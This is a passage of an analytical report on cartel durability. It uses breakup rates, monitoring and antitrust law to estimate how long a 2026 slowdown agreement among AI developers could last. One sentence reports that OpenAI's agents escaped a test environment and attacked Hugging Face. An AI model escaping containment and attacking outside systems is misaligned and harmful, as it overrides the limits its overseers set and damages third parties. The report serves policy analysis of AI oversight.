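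Comparing countries that adopted leniency at different times avoids some of these problems. *The effects of global leniency programs on margins and mergers* follows 54,189 firms from 1990 to 2012. It compares the profit margins and acquisitions of firms affected by leniency laws passed between 1993 and 2011 with those of firms based in countries that had not yet passed one. Margins can reflect undetected collusion, which data on convicted cartels leave out. Margins fell after the laws passed, which suggests that leniency reduced collusion. Firms also made more acquisitions, and some may have replaced agreements that had become too risky with mergers that had the same effect.

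Leniency clearly brings authorities more cases. It likely also discourages collusion, given the evidence from margins and Miller's estimates, but the size of this effect is uncertain. The evidence that it shortens the lives of existing cartels is the weakest, because the samples omit cartels at both ends.

### Cartels that the law allowed

If prosecution were the main cause of cartel breakups, legal cartels should last much longer than illegal ones, and some did. Japanese export cartels lasted ten years on average, and only one in eight lasted less than five. If they had broken up at a constant rate of 10 percent a year, about 40 percent would have ended within five years.

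The Japanese figure probably overstates how long such cartels last from formation. Jacquemin and colleagues studied cartels from 1967 to 1972, and some had lasted up to 19 years, which means many must have started well before 1967. As in Zhou's data, a sample of cartels in progress at a given time contains too many long-lived ones. The average duration of all the export cartels Japan allowed could have been considerably shorter.

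The Webb-Pomerene Act also gave American exporters legal protection, but half of the episodes Dick studied ended within 5.3 years. If they ended at a constant rate, about 12 percent of those still running ended each year. This is close to the overall rate for the 81 convicted international cartels and more than twice the rate for lawful Finnish and interwar cartels.

Legality alone therefore does not explain how long cartels last. The export associations contained only American firms, so many of them faced a large fringe of foreign competitors from the start. Dick's work supports this explanation. He compared 125 export industries that set up an association with 125 that did not, and found that associations were more common in growing markets where the United States had a large share.

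The American industry codes of 1933 to 1935, which Jason Taylor studied, cannot show how long legal cartels last, because the Supreme Court struck down the law behind them after less than two years. Every code still in force ended on the same day, so their lifetimes are censored, like those of cartels that the Second World War interrupted.

Governments can also enforce cartel agreements. American farmers may jointly decide output and prices under marketing orders. Darren Filson and colleagues found in 2001 that farmers were more likely to set one up in markets where supply and demand respond little to price, and where production is concentrated in one area or among a few growers. The study covers which markets form cartels, not how long they last, but it suggests that market conditions still matter when the state prevents cheating.

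Price agreements were common and lawful in Britain until the Restrictive Trade Practices Act of 1956, which required firms to register them. A new court could then end any agreement that the firms failed to show was in the public interest. After the court's first rulings went against the firms, most industries abandoned their agreements within a few years, including some that had lasted for decades through demand shocks and quarrels.

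Symeonidis found that concentration rose in industries after their cartels ended. When price competition returned, some firms left or merged, and the larger firms that remained had less need for an agreement. This matches the rise in acquisitions after leniency laws. The end of a cartel therefore does not always restore competition for long.

Evidence from lawful cartels suggests that the yearly breakup rate without prosecution can range from about 4 to 12 percent. The rate should be near the bottom of that range for cartels with government backing, few outside competitors and exclusive territories, and near the top for those competing with producers outside their country's law. Levenstein and Suslow estimate that 5 percent of modern international cartels break up naturally each year, which is near the bottom of the range, and they conclude that cartels are relatively stable without vigorous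 enforcement.

### Firms that collude again

A conviction ends a particular agreement but may not change how the firms behave. According to the economic policy series FREE Policy Briefs, 89 of the 510 firms that the European Commission fined between 1998 and 2014, about 17 percent, were multiple offenders. Only ten counted as repeat offenders on a stricter definition, and five as recidivists. Preliminary American figures for 1961 to 2013 show 113 multiple offenders and 14 repeat offenders.

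The gap is large because a firm can belong to several cartels at once. Rhône-Poulenc took part in the vitamins, methionine and methylglucamine cartels during the same years, so its three appearances in the Commission's files do not mean that it resumed colluding after being punished. Leniency policy also helps uncover overlapping cartels. Under Amnesty Plus, the US Department of Justice rewards a firm under investigation for one cartel if it reports another that the authorities do not know about.

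On the stricter count, only about 2 percent of the fined European firms were caught offending again. The true share must be higher, because some repeat offenders escape detection. If the authorities catch a third of cartels, the ten known repeat offenders would imply about 30 in total, or 6 percent of the fined firms. Even that may be too low, because firms fined near the end of the period had little time to offend again, and a firm that has already been fined may hide its next cartel more carefully.

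Whole industries, rather than individual firms, may be prone to collude again. Sugar and copper producers formed one cartel after another, sometimes with different members. If the cause is a feature of the market, such as high entry costs or a standardized product, heavier fines for repeat offenders will leave much of the problem unsolved. The authorities would have to change the conditions that made collusion attractive, perhaps by helping new producers enter or by blocking mergers among former members.

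## What the record suggests for an agreement among AI developers

Cartel members hold back output to raise prices. In 2026 the heads of several companies that build the most capable AI systems also proposed holding back, but because they feared losing control of what they were building. Their proposals point towards a restraint agreement, in which AI developers would delay or limit the training or release of more capable systems. As in a cartel, each developer could gain by breaking its promise while the others kept theirs, so the cartel record may help forecast how long such an agreement would last.

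### What developers had agreed to by December 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world lacked the tools to control the pace of AI progress deliberately, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools (Fortune, 2026). They did not call for a stop or a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*), and they could not commit their employers.

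Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, went further on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), he proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and their governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. He wrote that pacing did not mean halting. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, without waiting for other developers.

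Within nine hours, the four biggest developers had all endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). The other three were OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Google DeepMind, and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would bring in outside evaluators too, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*.

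On 29 September senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. AI Central's critical newsletter article *Incumbent Advantage* describes the text as 308 words long, with no enforcement mechanism or deadlines. Under the accord, each company should monitor its models, set up an internal team to verify the controls, submit to an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee the process. None of this concerns the pace of development. At a meeting on 3 December the signatories agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the year, and their board committees will aim to meet by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

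Some developers have also slowed down on their own. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, and temporarily stopped work on its next model. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training run of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and will make up for part of the delay.

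Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed it to pause development if its safeguards fell short, whatever its rivals did. In February 2026 Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that by June the company was offering to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and could prove it.

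None of these steps is a restraint agreement. The pauses and the evaluator pledges bind only the company that made them, and the accord has several signatories but is about monitoring. Private talks are harder to judge because any other topics they covered are not public. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed in September that his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, and Business Today cites a report that the three are planning an industry standards body.

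On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had already agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint contains no leaked emails or minutes. The plaintiffs rely on the executives' public statements and treat Amodei's essay as an offer that the others accepted. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. An economist would probably see the September statements as closer to tacit collusion than to an explicit agreement, because the executives agreed that progress should be slower but nobody has produced terms that a company could break.

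### The argument from base rates

A base rate is how often something happened in a group of comparable past cases. The argument for using cartels as that group has three premises:

1. A restraint agreement would give its members the same reasons to cheat as a cartel does.
2. Recorded cartels are therefore the right cases to compare it with.
3. The rates at which those cartels broke up would also hold for AI developers.

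It follows that an agreement among AI developers would last about as long as the cartels on record.

AI developers' incentives look similar to those of cartel members, since each developer would like its rivals to slow down while it carries on. In 2019, Amanda Askell and colleagues described safety in AI development as a collective action problem. An open letter in 2023 called for a six-month pause in training and attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but Felstead notes that no developer paused, since none could be confident that the others would follow. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the industry's engineers still thought no company could risk slowing down alone.

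Since then, developers have slowed down alone, which members of cartels seldom have reason to do. A potash producer that cuts its own output mostly loses sales to its rivals. A developer whose agents break into another company's servers faces investigators and angry customers, so it gains something from being careful whatever its rivals do. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, used this point against a joint slowdown, arguing that developers have a strong incentive to correct their own models because consumers will never buy a dangerous product. Part of what an agreement would require might therefore need no enforcement, but that part seems to be small, since Anthropic measures its own delay in weeks and Amodei hopes for a delay of a year or two.

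Cartels raise their members' profits, while a slowdown may lower them. In the simple model of cheating, only shared profit keeps members loyal, and a developer that earned less under the agreement than under open competition would stay only if it valued the lower risk enough. But profits could also rise, because a joint delay would spare every developer the expense of rushing to train its next model. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, thinks the big companies would gain. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, he called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that giants can afford and start-ups cannot. If he is right, shared profit would hold a restraint agreement together as it does an ordinary cartel. If the developers are right that they would be making a sacrifice, the agreement would be more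 fragile than a cartel.

People disagree about whether cartels are the right comparison. Sacks has called the developers' request for an antitrust exemption a pretext for building a cartel, according to Clubic. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that the proposals would burden young companies and protect established ones such as Anthropic. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* makes the narrower point that a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences when a competitor's model can pass it. By contrast, David Lawrence, a former policy director at the antitrust division of the US Department of Justice, has argued that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and promote competition, because a disaster would destroy far more output than a delay would.

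These writers disagree about whether an agreement would do harm, which is a separate question from how long it would last. An agreement can benefit the public and still give every member a reason to cheat. The more useful objection on duration is that nearly all recorded cartels fixed prices, quantities or territories, and an agreement on how fast to improve a product would be negotiated and policed differently. In at least one close parallel, several European carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion. It dated the agreement from 2009 to 2014, about as long as the average cartel lasted in several of the large samples. One case is too few to show that agreements on technology last as long as agreements on price.

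Even if the comparison is sound, the breakup rates may not apply to AI developers, because they are rates per calendar year. The makers of industrial copper tubes set their targets once a year, in an industry that changed slowly. AI developers would have to decide again, for each generation of models, what counts as too capable. If they had to do so three times a year and 12 percent of agreements failed each time, only 68 percent of agreements would last one year and 46 percent would last two. An annual breakup rate taken from chemicals or cement would then be much too low.

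The recorded breakup rates also depend partly on the law, since authorities broke up more than half of the modern international cartels. An agreement that a government approved would face only the other causes of breakup, which ended about 5 percent of these cartels a year.

### Survival over one, two and five years

The table shows the share of agreements that would still be in force after one, two and five years at three constant breakup rates. Each rate is the number of endings per year of operation, so the share surviving t years at a rate r is e^(−rt). These shares are slightly higher than they would be if the same percentage of the remaining agreements ended once a year.

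| Breakup rate | Where it comes from | One year | Two years | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Interwar cartels, including those still running when war broke out | 95% | 90% | 78% |
| 12% | 81 modern international cartels, all causes of breakup | 89% | 79% | 55% |
| 27% | Only the interwar cartels that ended before the war | 76% | 58% | 26% |

The lowest and highest rates describe the same set of interwar cartels, and the 27 percent rate greatly overstates how often they ended. It still belongs in the table because every sample leaves out agreements that collapsed before anyone recorded them. If half of all attempts were fragile and ended at a rate of 50 percent a year, while the other half ended at 12 percent, about 75 percent of all attempts would survive one year and 58 percent would survive two, almost the same as in the bottom row. Nobody knows how many attempts are fragile,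 but using the upper rows amounts to assuming that none are.

All three rows also begin on the day an agreement takes effect. The cartel record likewise omits talks that never produced an agreement, and in December 2026 the AI developers were still in talks.

Amodei wrote that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on making models safe. An agreement to slow down would have to last longer than the time it gains, unless development stopped completely. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". If the members worked at half their normal speed, an agreement would need two years to gain one and four to gain two. The chance of lasting four years is 82 percent at the lowest rate in the table, 62 percent at the middle one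 and 34 percent at the highest.

He has instead proposed a speed limit, under which a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using each new model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this offer hopelessly small. He makes what he calls an optimistic assumption, that six more generations of models will come before a dangerous level. Over six generations, 14-day waits add up to 84 days, while waits of 60 to 90 days add up to between 12 and 18 months, which is within the range that Amodei hopes for. Both totals are upper limits on the delay, since a developer can keep using its previous model for research while it waits.

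A fixed end date would encourage cheating. In the last month of a two-year agreement, members have no future profits left to protect, so each expects the others to cheat and has less reason to comply in the month before. Anthropic has said that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides. An agreement that ended when developers met a safety standard would have no known last day, though members would have a reason to argue about the standard.

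An agreement can also last without achieving its purpose. The methionine cartel continued after it had lost most of its effect on price, and the White House accord could last for a decade without slowing any developer down.

### How the AI industry compares with durable cartels

Four developers endorsed a slower pace in September, and six companies signed the accord. In the simple model, an agreement among four equal firms needs a discount factor of at least 0.75, and one among six needs 0.83. Any firm that borrows at ordinary interest rates would meet both thresholds. The measured effect of the number of members on the breakup rate is close to zero, so the small size of these groups is no reason to change the forecast, even though it ought to help.

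The proposed monitoring is stricter than that of most cartels. The cartonboard producers, for example, saw only anonymous totals, whereas embedded evaluators would work inside each developer and could see what it was training. Anthropic's evaluators, who have begun work, include METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and the consulting firm Accenture. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture 1 billion dollars over five years. The magazine questions the evaluators' independence because METR receives some of its money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. A rival would have reason to distrust an evaluator that the inspected company pays or has ties to.

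Early detection matters more here than in a price cartel because a cheat might keep what it gains. A firm that secretly undercuts its partners loses its advantage when they cut their prices too. A developer that secretly trains a better model still has the model after its rivals find out. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that restraint pays like a cartel, and that a cheat earns the whole joint profit Π for one year and then a fraction f of it in every later year. Staying in is at least as good as cheating when

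Π/n × 1/(1 − δ) ≥ Π + fΠ × δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (1 − 1/n)/(1 − f).

With four members, the required discount factor rises from 0.75 to 0.83 if the cheater keeps a tenth of the joint profit, and to 0.94 if it keeps a fifth. If it can keep a quarter or more, at least matching its share under the agreement, no amount of patience is enough. Evaluators who noticed a forbidden training run in its first weeks would keep the cheater's fraction small, but auditors who visited once a year might not.

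The cartel record gives little guidance on the value of monitoring, because most cartels monitored their members. The planned standards body resembles a trade association. Cartels that used trade associations broke up naturally less often, and antitrust action ended them more often. A developers' body could settle disputes about what a safety threshold means, but an antitrust plaintiff would ask for its minutes.

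No proposal so far includes a compensation scheme, although modern cartels that had one were much less likely to end in a natural breakup. Without one, the rate of natural breakup was about 7 percent a year instead of 5. Developers would need some way to compensate a company that stopped training while its rivals carried on below the limit, such as a share of revenue or access to computing power. The amount would be hard to agree on, and courts would see a payment between competitors for holding back a product as strong evidence of a cartel.

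Demand for AI is growing very fast, and theory and evidence disagree about whether growth helps an agreement last. If profits double every year, four firms in the simple model need a discount factor of only 0.375 to sustain an agreement, because future profits are so much larger than present ones. But Japanese export cartels lasted less long where demand grew faster, and a developer that expects to win a growing market resembles the successful German firms that tired of their cartels' limits. A company that believes the next two years will settle who leads the industry will not give much weight to profits after that.

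Developers need a great deal of cash. Anthropic raised 81.3 billion dollars when it listed on the stock exchange in November, the largest such sale in history according to UA.News, and OpenAI has also filed to go public. If the ratio of 3.4 for cartels with a member that could not cover its interest applied on top of the 7 percent, it would raise the rate to about 24 percent a year. The ratio may not apply, because it concerns firms in debt, and a company that has just sold shares pays no interest on the money it raised. Shareholders can still press for growth, though, and Google, which has a large and profitable business outside AI, can wait longer than a company that sells only AI.

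The most serious problem for a restraint agreement is the fringe, meaning the developers who don't join. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, trail the leading closed models by months, and several of the strongest come from Chinese companies that no American agreement would cover. Meta also did not endorse the slowdown in September. In the vitamin B6 cartel, Chinese producers outside the agreement made it unworkable within about three years.

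Developers outside the agreement also limit how much time it can gain, even if no member cheats. Suppose they are six months behind the members and keep up their pace. If the members stop completely, the outsiders catch up after six months. If the members work at half speed, the outsiders catch up after a year, when the members have made six months' progress. In both cases, more capable systems arrive six months later than they would have, a delay equal to the original lead. To gain a year or two, the members would need a lead that long, or the outsiders would have to slow down too.

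If the leaders slowed down, outsiders that depend on them might slow down too. Some developers train their models on the output of more capable ones, a practice called distillation, and they would have less to copy. Amodei wants to lengthen the lead by restricting sales of advanced chips to China and stopping unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Chinese state media read the plan as an attempt to hold China back. China Daily compared it to a club that drafts its membership rules before it announces the guest list, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Cartels often tried to shut out rivals too, but the estimates do not show that this made them last longer.

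### Whether an agreed slowdown would be lawful

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits against their harms. They condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, without considering the justification. Felstead argues that a coordinated pause has the form of an agreement to limit output, because competitors would promise to stop developing and releasing products.

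A safety motive might not protect an agreement from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would make buildings dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected the defence as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. John Bergmayer, a lawyer at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, told Clubic that competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output and only then at its aims. He thinks the developers should have stressed joint work on safety procedures, with slower releases as a by-product. Lawrence would protect an agreement on similar grounds, under a doctrine that allows restrictions secondary to a legitimate joint purpose.

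The legal risk depends on how a scheme is designed. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed one in 2023 in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and, if one fails, all of them pause work on similar models until the danger is under control. Felstead sees little legal risk if each developer decides for itself whether to pause, but a great deal if they sign a contract to pause together. An intermediate option is for each developer to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses. But the commitments, notification, verification and penalties that would make a pause hold are also what a plaintiff needs to prove that an agreement exists. Illegal cartels have long faced the same trade-off, because the records they use to check that members comply are also evidence against them.

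No American official has said on record that an agreed slowdown would be lawful. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects officials' statements on safety cooperation in general. Stanley Woodward, who heads the antitrust division of the Department of Justice, suggested that existing law could accommodate such cooperation and offered to meet any developer with a concern. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, was suspicious and said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." Two former officials, Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, also saw no need for an exemption. Kanter reasoned that the law does not forbid genuine collaboration on safety, though he distinguished sharing information about threats from cartel-like conduct.

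Developers have differed over whether they need permission to cooperate. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, and Lehane said the three companies could work together on safety without one. But according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies have approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The developers' positions are easier to reconcile if they concern different kinds of cooperation. Sharing a list of security flaws is unlikely to break antitrust law, but agreeing on release dates might.

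Developers also lack general guidance. The two federal agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024. They opened an inquiry into new guidelines in February 2026, and the Department of Justice has reportedly considered guidance on AI safety. In mid-November, antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still asking for guidance. Most of them opposed a formal exemption, and one warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Several suggested the business review letter, in which the department tells a firm whether it would challenge a particular plan. Such a letter would not bind the states or private plaintiffs, who can sue for three times their losses.

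The annual rate of antitrust breakup is a poor guide here, because it comes from secret cartels that authorities had to find, and a restraint agreement among AI developers would be public. The agreement would face one large risk, that a court or agency would strike it down for all its members at once, much as the first court rulings ended most British cartels after 1956. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead 2025) adds that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter developers from collaborating at all.

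A rough forecast can combine the two kinds of risk. At the 7 percent rate for cartels without a compensation scheme, about 87 percent of agreements would survive two years. If there is also a one-in-three chance that a court or an agency ends the agreement in that time, the figure falls to 58 percent, the same as at the highest rate in the table. The one-in-three chance is a guess, and the 7 percent rate doesn't account for the failures missing from the data or the faster pace of AI. A two-year survival estimate below 60 percent is therefore easier to defend than the 90 percent that the lowest rate implies, and it applies only if the developers first sign an agreement.

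Government approval could remove most of the legal risk, and a statute would remove more of it. Felstead points out that if Congress required developers to stop at certain thresholds, obeying the law would not be a conspiracy. Amodei now favours legislation. On 30 November he proposed mandatory audits and speed limits, and suggested giving the government the power to block training or releases. A statute would also bind companies that refuse to join, which no cartel could do without a government's help, although an American law would not apply to developers in China. Congress had passed no such law by the start of December, eleven weeks after his first essay.
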